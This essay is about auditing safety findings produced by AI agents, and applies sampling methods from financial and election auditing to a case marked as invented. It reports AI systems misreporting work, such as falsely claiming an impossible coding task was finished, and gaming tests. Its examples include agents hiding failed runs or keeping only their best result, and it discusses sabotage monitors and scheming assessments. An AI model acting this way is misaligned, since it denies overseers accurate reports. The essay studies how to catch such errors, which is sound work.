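| Automatic check | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement is the author's claim |
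| Symbolic computation | The result holds under the stated assumptions | A check of a few cases was not reported as a general result |
| Statistical software | The estimates are right for the data and model supplied | The data and model are the ones described |
| Simulation | The solution fits the model as programmed | The model and settings are the ones described |

### Checking the claim as stated

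Every check in the table can miss a mistranslated claim. The tool examines a formal statement, a script or a model, and someone (increasingly an AI agent) has to translate the author's claim into that form. If the translation is wrong, the tool can produce a correct result about something the author didn't claim.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to turn the proof into Lean, it used the right factorisation without pointing out the error, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

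Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the written paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest statement in the Lean code uses m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. The mismatch does not affect Lean's verification of the main theorem, but a mathematician who borrows the lemma from the paper would rely on an estimate that the cited Lean code does not prove. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper's lemma is false.

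Whether the mismatch matters depends on how someone plans to use the work, much as materiality in an audit depends on how people will use the financial statements. A reader who needs only the main theorem can rely on the Lean proof after comparing its statement with the written one, but anyone who wants to reuse the method has to check the written argument.

Safety findings can have the same problem, often in less technical ways. Suppose an agent claims that a monitor "stops 92% of sabotage attempts", and a script run on the log confirms that the monitor flagged 460 of 500 attempts. If 100 of those flags came after the saboteur had already deleted the files, the monitor stopped at most 360 attempts, or 72%. The script and the log are both accurate, but nobody has checked whether the flags came early enough to stop the sabotage.

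Eigner and colleagues propose catching such mismatches by writing down the exact claim before running any tool. Afterwards, an auditor who has not seen the builder's reasoning describes in plain words what each tool tested and compares that description with the claim. The auditor also changes something that should affect the result and repeats the check. In the monitor example, the auditor could move every flag to after the deletion. If the script still outputs 92%, it does not measure whether the monitor stops anything.

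Some claims have more than one reasonable meaning, so a person has to choose. Eigner and colleagues tested the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so their system proved the claim when 0.37 was treated as rounded and refuted it when 0.37 was treated as exact. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity of this kind in mathematical writing. That result concerns the hardest cases, but a careful reader can settle many ordinary ones in minutes.

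Eigner and colleagues would have people first check claims with two possible readings, a partial match, or disagreement between tools, and give less attention to claims that several different tools have proved. They have run the tools on only two short claims and have not tried the full audit, so nobody knows how many mismatches it would catch. They also point out that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will look clean and be ranked among those that people are least likely to examine.

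## Errors that a larger sample does not catch

If every checking tool makes the same mistake, checking more claims will not reveal it. Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, discuss errors of this kind in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026). They describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the safety research on the next. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that shared errors could give a laboratory a confident but badly wrong assessment, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

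### Mistakes that reviewers tend to miss

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are *crisp*, which means experts can reliably agree on whether the work is right. *Fuzzy* tasks have no such standard. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people get it right even though they could not write down a rule for it. Judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is harder to supervise, because human judgment may be systematically wrong. Most 19th-century physicists, for example, accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and it took new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity to change their minds.

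Alignment research contains many such judgments. Researchers can't put a dangerous model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on an honesty test, and then judge how much they can infer from the results.

Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose agents make 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. One round of review leaves 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors. A second round by similar reviewers would catch only 18 of those 100. If the laboratory also trains its agents on the reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid the obvious errors but get no feedback on most of the subtle ones.

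Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to checking human researchers' work might never look at the file name.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Its evidence about current models includes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. This shows that agents misreport their work, but a reviewer can catch such a false report fairly easily. Nobody has measured how many subtle errors survive review, and doing so would be hard because someone would first have to find them.

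### A shared bug and a shared blind spot

Suppose one bug in a widely used program has made 5% of a laboratory's many thousands of findings false. The table shows the chance that at least one check reveals the bug if checkers pick findings at random.

| Checker | 60 checks | 600 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every case | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Recognises each case half the time, at random | 78% | Almost 100% |
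| Has a 50% chance of understanding this kind of bug, and otherwise misses every case | 48% | 50% |
| Shares the mistaken assumption behind the bug | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, each check has a 2.5% chance of revealing the bug, so 60 checks all miss it with probability 0.975⁶⁰, or 22%. Increasing the sample to 119 checks makes up for this kind of carelessness and restores the 95% chance of finding the bug. A larger sample helps very little in the third row and not at all in the fourth. Sampling can therefore find errors that share a cause, as long as the same cause does not affect the checker.

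The second and third checkers both miss half of the cases on average, so a laboratory cannot tell them apart by their overall miss rate. It could instead have the same reviewer examine several known examples of one bug. A careless reviewer would catch some of them, but one who did not understand the bug would miss them all.

Errors with a shared cause are easier to trace, because someone who finds one can search for every other finding that used the same program. But the sample has to be spread across many projects to catch the first one. If a bug falsifies every finding in 5% of projects, and a checker saves time by examining ten findings from each of six projects, the chance of including an affected project is only 26%.

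### How often different models make the same mistakes

A laboratory that wants a checker without the producer's blind spots might use a different AI model. Whether this works depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore become less useful for catching each other's remaining mistakes.

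Using random guessing as the baseline can overstate how closely models' errors are linked, because some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. After this correction, pairs of models still failed together more often than chance would explain, though by a smaller margin. A checker has less reason to make the correction, since a mistake shared by the producer and the checker gets through whatever its cause.

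Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effective votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would raise it above 2.6.

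All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A laboratory that treats a unanimous verdict from an AI panel as nearly certain could be badly overconfident.

By a similar estimate, panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli cautions that all the tasks were classifications or simple preferences, and that the correlation may differ in work such as code review.

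Similar patterns have turned up elsewhere:

- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, less than the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98%.
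- In programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs. Combining them by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

These correlations matter whenever a laboratory counts two AI reviews as two layers of protection. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 9% of flaws get past both reviewers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, about 17% do (0.30² + 0.39 × 0.30 × 0.70), nearly twice as many.

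### Whether a different model family helps

A model is probably the worst choice to check its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to medical questions about images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced it itself, even after allowing for how lenient each model was in general.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much the share of correct answers rose when a model acting as verifier filtered out answers it judged wrong. Filtering helped most when the verifier came from a different model family and least when a model judged its own answers. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

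Kohli's results seem to conflict with this, but the two studies used different baselines. In Kohli's study, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families (0.44 compared with 0.39), and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model also made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. However, Lu and colleagues compared different families mainly with self-checking, whereas Kohli compared them with full independence, so a checker from a second family can be better than a copy of the producer and still be far from independent.

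*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment closer to research review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 43% of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's model found 57%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a more independent one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model.

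A laboratory can measure how similar two models are instead of relying on their brand names. Tieman and Markou did this by compressing text the models wrote. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models share patterns. After they adjusted for how often each character appeared, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. A more direct test for a checker of safety findings would be to give both models research with known flaws and count the flaws that both miss.

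### Which of auditing's safeguards carry over

Auditors also worry about whether checkers are independent, but they focus mostly on the checkers' interests. In its rule on auditor independence, the SEC (2021) looks first at whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, or makes the auditor check their own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or advocate for the client. The detailed rules even cover investments held by an auditor's immediate family.

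Two accountants who learned the same mistaken method could satisfy every part of this rule and still approve the same wrong figure. The rule would also be too weak for AI reviewers. A copy of the model that produced a finding would arguably be checking its own work, and another model from the same company might have a conflict of interest. A competitor's model avoids both problems but can still make similar errors. Claude and Gemini come from competing companies, yet their errors were the most similar of any pair in Kohli's panel.

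Using specialists addresses shared beliefs more directly. An auditor who cannot judge the value of an oil field can hire a geologist. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, the auditor must assess the specialist's skill and objectivity, and must do extra work or hire someone else if the specialist's ties to the company affect that objectivity. The specialist can test the company's estimate or produce a separate one with their own assumptions and methods. Similarly, someone checking a monitor that caught 92% of sabotage attempts could ask a computer security expert to design new attempts without seeing the old ones. This helps only if the expert doesn't share the research team's ideas about what sabotage looks like, and such an expert may be hard to find in a small field.

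The PCAOB also requires auditors to vary their tests somewhat unpredictably from year to year. They can arrive unannounced, change the timing of their tests, or examine small items and accounts that they would normally leave out. For AI research, this matters most if agents receive feedback from the checks. If checkers always skip findings with a low decision weight, training gives agents no incentive to get those findings right.

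The standard calls for unpredictability in the procedures used as well as in the items selected. Selecting findings unpredictably does not help a checker who would miss the error in any of them. A laboratory could rerun the code for some findings, rewrite the test from scratch for others, and trace others back to the computing cluster's records. An error that one procedure always misses may then show up under another.

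When auditors find signs of fraud, they widen their inquiry. The PCAOB also has them consider whether several people may have colluded, and whether this makes the evidence already gathered unreliable. Copies of an AI model can produce the same distortion without communicating, because they share weights. If one agent appears to have deliberately hidden failed runs, the laboratory should therefore re-examine other findings by that model and any findings it reviewed. This approach also works for honest mistakes, but it begins only after someone notices a problem.

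### Changing the method or the people

A laboratory can also change how it checks. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can find errors in its own earlier work by recalculating a number, looking up a source that the first attempt ignored, concentrating on a single claim, or following a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. A model that repeats a calculation from the raw data may catch an error that a different model would miss when reading the finished report.

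The table compares four ways of making a second check different from the first.

| What changes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new session with the same model | Random slips | The model's regular mistakes |
| A model from another family | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that most models make |
| A new method, with new code and data | Bugs and flawed measurements | A wrong assumption behind both methods |
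| A human team working from the original question | Mistakes that AI models share | Mistakes that people also tend to make |

Human teams may miss some of these errors too. Kohli found that people's errors were less correlated with each other than models' errors were, but did not measure how much people's errors overlap with models' errors. If agents' training has already removed the errors that people notice, human reviewers may struggle to find the rest. A team that designs its own experiment without reading the agent's report has a better chance, because it does not rely on spotting mistakes in the agent's work.

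When rechecking an important finding, it makes sense to change several things at once, such as who does the check, the test program and the written plan. A human team that reuses the agent's test program can repeat the program's bug, and another model family that follows the same written plan can repeat the plan's mistake.

### Ten papers that rest on one framework

Even if each finding is correct on its own terms, a laboratory can combine them wrongly. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the *persona selection model*, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong about scheming.

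The example has no numbers, so suppose there is a 20% chance, before the research begins, that the model is scheming. Each paper always reports no scheming when the model isn't scheming, and does so a third of the time when it is. If the ten papers are independent and all report no scheming, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, the papers would report no scheming whether or not there was any. The chance of scheming after ten such papers is then 2.4%. That is more than 5,000 times as high as in the independent case, although the papers are the same. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave the chance at 2.4%. One paper that did not depend on the theory and also found no scheming would lower it to 0.8%.

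Spot checks of the ten papers would not reveal the problem, because the code, the data and the reasoning from the theory could all be sound. An auditor would do better to treat the theory as a key item. If each paper has a decision weight of 8%, the theory has a weight of 80% and deserves a more thorough check than any single paper. The laboratory could begin by listing the assumptions behind each finding and adding up the weight that rests on each assumption. People who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have proposed doing this with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others.

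Any list of what the papers have in common will be incomplete. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three sources of shared uncertainty: the agents have weights and training data in common, human reviewers have common biases, and researchers use the same methods and concepts. It is easy to see that two papers use the same technique, but much harder to see that two agents learned the same mistaken belief in training. What the papers have in common can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to interfere with its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed it could not may become invalid at once.

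A laboratory could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few decisive papers instead of hundreds. But if an agent chooses those papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgment of which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents might instead run a few new studies designed to capture the lessons of the larger body of research. People could then check these new studies more thoroughly. They propose this as a topic for future research and have not tested it.

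### How far measurable findings escape the problem

Much safety research is measurable. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a large part of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Anthropic's benchmark-based study of 1,601 methods is research of this kind. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He also lists faults in earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit the tests for its code. The discovery of these faults suggests that ordinary testing can reveal a good deal.

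This reply is strong for a claim such as "the monitor flagged 460 of these 500 attempts", because a person can check the logs, and a sample of such claims can support an estimate of the error rate. It is weaker for "the monitor would catch a scheming model", which also depends on whether the 500 attempts resemble what such a model would do. Checking more logs does not test judgments of this kind, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that even work that seems clear-cut contains them, including which behaviours to test for and how to interpret what the model did.

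Later experiments or practical failures usually correct bad scientific judgments over time. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay on the forum LessWrong argues that alignment has less of this protection, because capabilities research can ultimately be tested against objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty. This overstates the difference for today's models, whose misbehaviour often shows up in use, where researchers can learn from it. The argument is more persuasive for a future model that could cause serious harm the first time a laboratory wrongly judged it safe.

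## A worked sampling plan for AI-produced safety findings

A sampling plan for AI-produced findings can borrow some rules from the comprehension audit, although that audit tests whether people understand the research, not whether its result is true.

### How comprehension audits select work

Bodkin and colleagues give the auditors a budget of audits for each period and let them combine random selection with selection by risk. When selecting by risk, the auditors can consider importance, warning signs such as a fall in review comments, and whether they have neglected a particular team. The auditors report the random audits separately from the others.

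The auditors then read the code, the design and the results before they tell the team about the audit. If this reassures them, they can cancel the meeting and write a short report explaining why. They can't cancel an audit selected at random. Otherwise they would tend to drop the work that people understood well, and the failure rate among the remaining random audits would be too high.

The table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure.

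| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of the work would fail, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or just under 1%. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding a failure. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it is less reliable if one team fails repeatedly for the same reason. Seventeen passes are also weak evidence of a low failure rate, because the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

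Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits would take about 4,100 hours. They therefore recommend relying more on warning signs when failures are rare.

One of their fictional examples shows why a laboratory would need another kind of check. An engineer preparing a report for a release sees a six-point swing in one benchmark, reruns the test with a new random seed on a different machine, and reports only the second result. Under questioning, the engineer cannot justify leaving out the first run. The team still passes, because the engineer understands what was done and where the reasoning was weak. A committee that relies on the benchmark score therefore also needs someone to test the score itself.

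### An invented release decision

The following case and all its figures are invented. A laboratory's argument for releasing a model rests on 1,000 findings from AI agents. The findings share 1,000 points of decision weight, so a finding worth 10 points provides 1% of the support for the conclusion. The release committee decides it can tolerate false findings worth up to 50 points in total. For each finding, it also records how far a replication may differ from the original before it treats the finding as false, so that only material errors count.

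Twelve findings total 400 points, an average of 33 each. Two false findings of average size would exceed the 50-point limit, so the laboratory treats all twelve as key items and replicates them. If a finding fails to replicate, the laboratory removes it from the argument, and the committee decides whether the remaining findings still justify release.

The other 988 findings carry 600 points, and none carries more than 15. The laboratory samples them by weight, as auditors do in monetary unit sampling. At 95% confidence, with no false findings expected, the number of replications is

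n = 600 × 3.0 / 50 = 36

If exactly 50 of the 600 points are false, each draw has a 1-in-12 chance of hitting a false finding, and the chance that all 36 draws miss is about 4.4%. A 15-point finding has a 90% chance of being selected, and an average finding, worth 0.6 points, has a chance of just under 4%.

A laboratory that wanted certainty would need far more replications. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* that the best method would then be to check items from largest to smallest until the unchecked ones are together too small to matter. If all 988 findings had equal weight, that would take 906 replications.

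The sample of 36 uses the whole 50-point limit for the 988 findings, which is reasonable only if the twelve replications leave no false findings among the important ones. If the laboratory reserves 10 points for mistakes in its own replications, the sample rises to 45.

### Replications or spot checks

Suppose a replication takes 40 hours and a spot check takes 4, but a spot check catches only 60% of false findings. The laboratory then needs 36 / 0.6 = 60 spot checks to replace the 36 replications. Each has a 5% chance of exposing a false finding if 50 points are false, and 60 of them all miss about 4.6% of the time. (With 60 draws, any finding worth more than 10 points is certain to come up, perhaps twice. One spot check of each is still enough to keep the risk just under 5%.)

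The laboratory can also replicate 10 of the 60 findings to see what the spot checks miss.

| Plan for the 988 findings | Replications | Spot checks | Hours for the 988 | Hours including the 12 key findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replications only | 36 | 0 | 1,440 | 1,920 |
| Spot checks only | 0 | 60 | 240 | 720 |
| Spot checks with follow-up | 10 | 60 | 640 | 1,120 |

Replicating all 1,000 findings would take 40,000 hours. Under each of the three plans, more than 900 findings get only the automated checks that the laboratory runs on everything.

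If readers miss flaws at random, spot checks would need fewer hours than replications, even if they caught only slightly more than 10% of false findings. But if an agent has kept only its best run, readers will miss the problem every time, and more spot checks won't help. The ten replications are there to catch flaws of this kind.

Before the spot checks begin, the laboratory should randomly choose which ten of the 60 findings to replicate. It should not tell the readers which ones it chose, because they might take more care with those ten. Since it replicates one in six, each false finding in the sample that a reader passed represents six among the 60. One such miss therefore projects to 6/60 of the weight, or 60 points, which is over the limit.

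Ten successful replications prove much less. Suppose 50 points are false and the spot checks do catch 60% of false findings. The 60 findings would include about five false ones, and readers would catch three. There is about a 69% chance that neither of the two they missed would be among the ten replicated findings. For flaws that no spot check can reveal, only the ten replications count as evidence, and they support a limit of 600 × 3.0 / 10 = 180 points. The plan with ten replications thus keeps errors that spot checks can reveal below 50 points, but could leave up to 180 points of errors that they can't. Thirty-six replications would keep the two kinds together below 50 points but take 800 more hours. The extra time seems worthwhile for a decision that could do great harm if it were wrong.

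There is a formula for how many of the spot-checked findings to replicate. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, consider a cheap rater and an expensive, more accurate one. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of the average rating comes from sending the expensive rater this share of the items:

p = √( (c / C) × E / (V − E) )

Here c and C are the costs of a cheap and an expensive rating, E is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and V is the variance of the expensive one. In the invented case, c / C is 4/40. If one in twelve of the selected findings is false, V is 1/12 × 11/12, or 0.076. The spot checks miss 40% of the false findings, so E is 0.033. The formula gives 28%, or about 17 of the 60 findings. If spot checks caught 80% of false findings, it would give 10.

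The formula is only a rough guide here because it is designed to estimate an average precisely, whereas the laboratory wants a low chance of accepting too much false weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that an evaluator should use the expensive rater more often where the cheap one is less reliable. The laboratory could replicate more of the findings that depend on discarded runs or long logs, as long as every finding keeps some chance of selection.

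The sample may contain too few false findings to measure the 60% catch rate well. The laboratory could instead plant a flaw in each of ten sound findings and mix those findings in with the others. If readers caught at least nine of the flaws, it could be 95% confident that they catch 60% or more of flaws like those. That takes 40 hours of reading, plus the time to create the flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, so the laboratory should copy them from past mistakes where it can.

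### Moving checks toward the doubtful findings

It may seem wasteful to spread checks by weight alone when some kinds of finding are more likely to be wrong. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human checks among many tasks that an AI model has already attempted. If all the quantities are known, the best number of checks for each task is proportional to

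√( importance × difficulty / cost )

Difficulty is the variation in human answers that the AI model's predictions do not explain. The number of checks is proportional to the square root of difficulty, so a task nine times as difficult gets three times as many checks.

Suppose 400 of the 600 points come from findings about run monitoring, of which 2% are false, and 200 come from findings that depend on serving code, of which 10% are false. Assume for simplicity that an AI reviewer's predictions don't help. The difficulties are then 0.02 × 0.98 and 0.10 × 0.90. If points measure importance and all checks have equal costs, the rule assigns 24 of the 60 spot checks to monitoring and 36 to serving code. Selection by weight would assign about 40 and 20.

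The new division makes sense if the 2% and 10% estimates are right. If they are wrong, it weakens the 50-point limit, because the laboratory would have used a mistaken estimate of where errors are rare to justify checking fewer findings there. Even if 24 spot checks of the monitoring findings turn up no errors, that group alone could still contain 400 × 3.0 / (24 × 0.6) = 83 false points.

The possible savings are also modest. In a survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, Ye and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. In simulations with greater variation between tasks, the saving reached 22.7%. A laboratory with little data on its own errors would do better to select the basic 60 by weight and use the square-root rule only for extra checks.

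### Relying on tested controls

The laboratory may have other reasons to trust its findings. Suppose it has tested its automated code review and believes the review would miss a material level of error half the time, and it believes the same of its comparisons with earlier results. The PCAOB's table would then allow a 20% sampling risk instead of 5%. The factor falls from 3.0 to 1.61, and 600 × 1.61 / 50 gives 20 replications, or 33 spot checks.

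Auditors of European Union spending reason in a similar way. In one example from the European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), they use 80% confidence because earlier audits of the management systems gave moderate assurance. In another, where assurance was low, they use 90%.

The value of the reduction depends on which plan the laboratory uses. If it relies on replications, it does 16 fewer and saves 640 hours. If it relies on spot checks, it does 27 fewer and saves only 108 hours. Testing the code review could easily take longer than that, since examining 60 review records at two hours each would take 120 hours.

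If the code review and the comparison always miss the same flaws, the allowable sampling risk is only 10%, and the laboratory needs 28 replications. A laboratory that uses spot checks should therefore keep all 60, since it would save little by trusting its controls.

### When one of the 36 is false

Now suppose the laboratory chooses the plan with 36 replications. Thirty-five findings hold up and one turns out to be wholly false. Under the European Commission's method, the auditor adds an allowance for sampling risk to the projected error:

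| Step | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 600 / 36 | 16.7 |
| Projected false weight | 16.7 × 100% | 16.7 |
| Basic allowance | 16.7 × 3.0 | 50.0 |
| Extra allowance for the first error | 16.7 × (4.74 − 3.00 − 1) | 12.3 |
| **Upper limit** | | **79.0** |

The 4.74 is the factor for one error at 95% confidence, and 3.0 is the factor for none. The projected 16.7 points are well under the 50-point limit, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 79, so the sample does not support the conclusion. The European Commission treats such a result as inconclusive. The result would count as evidence of too much error only if the projection exceeded the limit, which would take four false findings.

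Even a partial error would make the sample fail, because a sample with no errors already gives an upper limit of exactly 50. The plan can therefore often reject good research. If only 10 of the 600 points were false, 36 replications would still include a false finding about 45% of the time. A laboratory that expects one false finding can start with 600 × 4.74 / 50, or 57 replications, and accept at most one false finding. The same research would then pass about 75% of the time instead of 55%, but the replications would take 840 more hours.

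After the failure, the laboratory should hold back the release and find the cause of the error. If the cause was a faulty scoring script, the laboratory should check every finding that used it. The European Commission has auditors exclude the results of such targeted checks from the error rate for the random sample. If 8 of 30 findings from the faulty script are false, that is weak evidence about findings that never used it.

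Fixing the script does not justify declaring the problem isolated and counting the other 35 replications as a clean sample, because almost any error looks isolated once someone has described its cause narrowly enough. If the laboratory always excused one false finding in this way, it would accept research with 50 false points about 19% of the time, instead of 4.4%.

### A rule for widening the checks

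To continue honestly, the laboratory needs more randomly selected replications. The European Commission suggests recalculating the sample size with the projected error as the expected error. At 95% confidence, its formula multiplies the expected error by 1.6:

n = 600 × 3.0 / (50 − 16.7 × 1.6) = 78

The laboratory would do 42 more replications, and the enlarged sample would pass if it contained no more than two false findings. Extending a sample after a failure raises the risk of wrongly accepting the findings. If 50 findings are false, the chance of passing under the two-stage rule is about 6%, which is slightly too high.

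Election auditors have dealt with the same problem because they often examine ballots in stages. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes calculations that allow for errors found in earlier stages, even when auditors deliberately target some batches of ballots. Shekhar and colleagues extend such methods to financial audits, where items differ in size. Their method lets an auditor check the results after every item and stop at any point without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion above the chosen level.

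The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version for the invented case, the laboratory starts with a stake of 1 and bets that fewer than 50 points are false. Each sound finding multiplies the stake by 1.069, and each false one multiplies it by 0.24. (Each multiplier is the probability of that result if 2% of the weight is false, divided by its probability if 8.3% is false, which is 50 points out of 600.) If 50 or more points are false, the bets do not favour the laboratory, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The laboratory can therefore accept the findings as soon as the stake reaches 20.

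| False findings so far | Total replications needed to accept | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 68 | 2,720 |
| 2 | 90 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 112 | 4,480 |

If no false findings turn up, this rule requires nine more replications than the fixed sample of 36. But the laboratory knows from the start that each false finding will require about 22 more replications, so nobody has to negotiate an extension just before a release. The laboratory must choose this rule before the first replication, not after a fixed sample has failed.

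The full method handles partly false findings and can use predictions from an AI reviewer. In simulations, Shekhar and colleagues found that accurate predictions reduced the number of items to check and that the method learned to ignore inaccurate predictions. A laboratory could therefore use an AI reviewer without first deciding how far to trust it.

At some point the laboratory will run out of time or people. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* lets auditors who cannot reach 95% confidence either get more evidence by other means or limit the scope of their conclusion. If the findings in doubt concern the tools that make sabotage possible, the committee might release the model without those tools. It should not keep the full conclusion and quietly lower the confidence level.

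Repeated failures call for a stronger response than a larger sample. Under the comprehension audit proposal, a unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. A laboratory could apply the same rule to a research group whose samples keep failing, since the cause is probably how the group works.

### Changing the weights

All these numbers depend on weights that people assign by judgment, so the laboratory should check how the numbers change with the weights. In the table, the total stays at 1,000 points, the limit stays at 50, and the laboratory uses only replications.

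| Weights | Points left for sampling | Key findings | Sampled replications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| The 12 key findings carry 200 points | 800 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| The 12 key findings carry 600 points | 400 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Eight more findings carry 20 points each | 440 | 20 | 27 | 47 |

Adding eight key findings hardly changes the total number of replications, because they leave fewer points to sample. The total depends more on how much of the conclusion rests on many small findings, and most of all on the limit. Reducing the limit from 50 to 25 points doubles the sampled replications from 36 to 72. The committee should therefore spend more time debating the limit than whether a finding deserves 3 points or 4.

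Large mistakes in individual weights are more dangerous. A finding that should carry 40 points but receives 1 has only a 6% chance of selection, whereas the laboratory would certainly have replicated it at the correct weight. If any of the 988 findings could deserve up to twice its assigned weight, then in the worst case every false finding deserves twice its assigned weight, and a clean sample of 36 supports a limit of 100 points instead of 50. Restoring the 50-point limit would take 72 replications.

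A weight of zero is worse still, because the finding can never be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a page from an audit software manual, warns that the method works best when no items have a value of zero for this reason. The laboratory can set a minimum weight. At 0.25 points, for example, a finding would have a 1.5% chance of selection. A minimum weight doesn't help find anything missing from the list altogether. To look for missing findings, someone has to start from the conclusion and ask what evidence each part of it needs.

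The laboratory should treat any finding that could reverse the decision by itself, and any assumption that many findings share, as a key item, regardless of how many points it has.

### Who should assign the weights

Neither the agents that produced the findings nor the researchers who supervised them should set the weights, because they could give a weak finding a low weight and so make a check unlikely. The people who will do the replications have a milder conflict of interest, because lower weights can mean less work for them.

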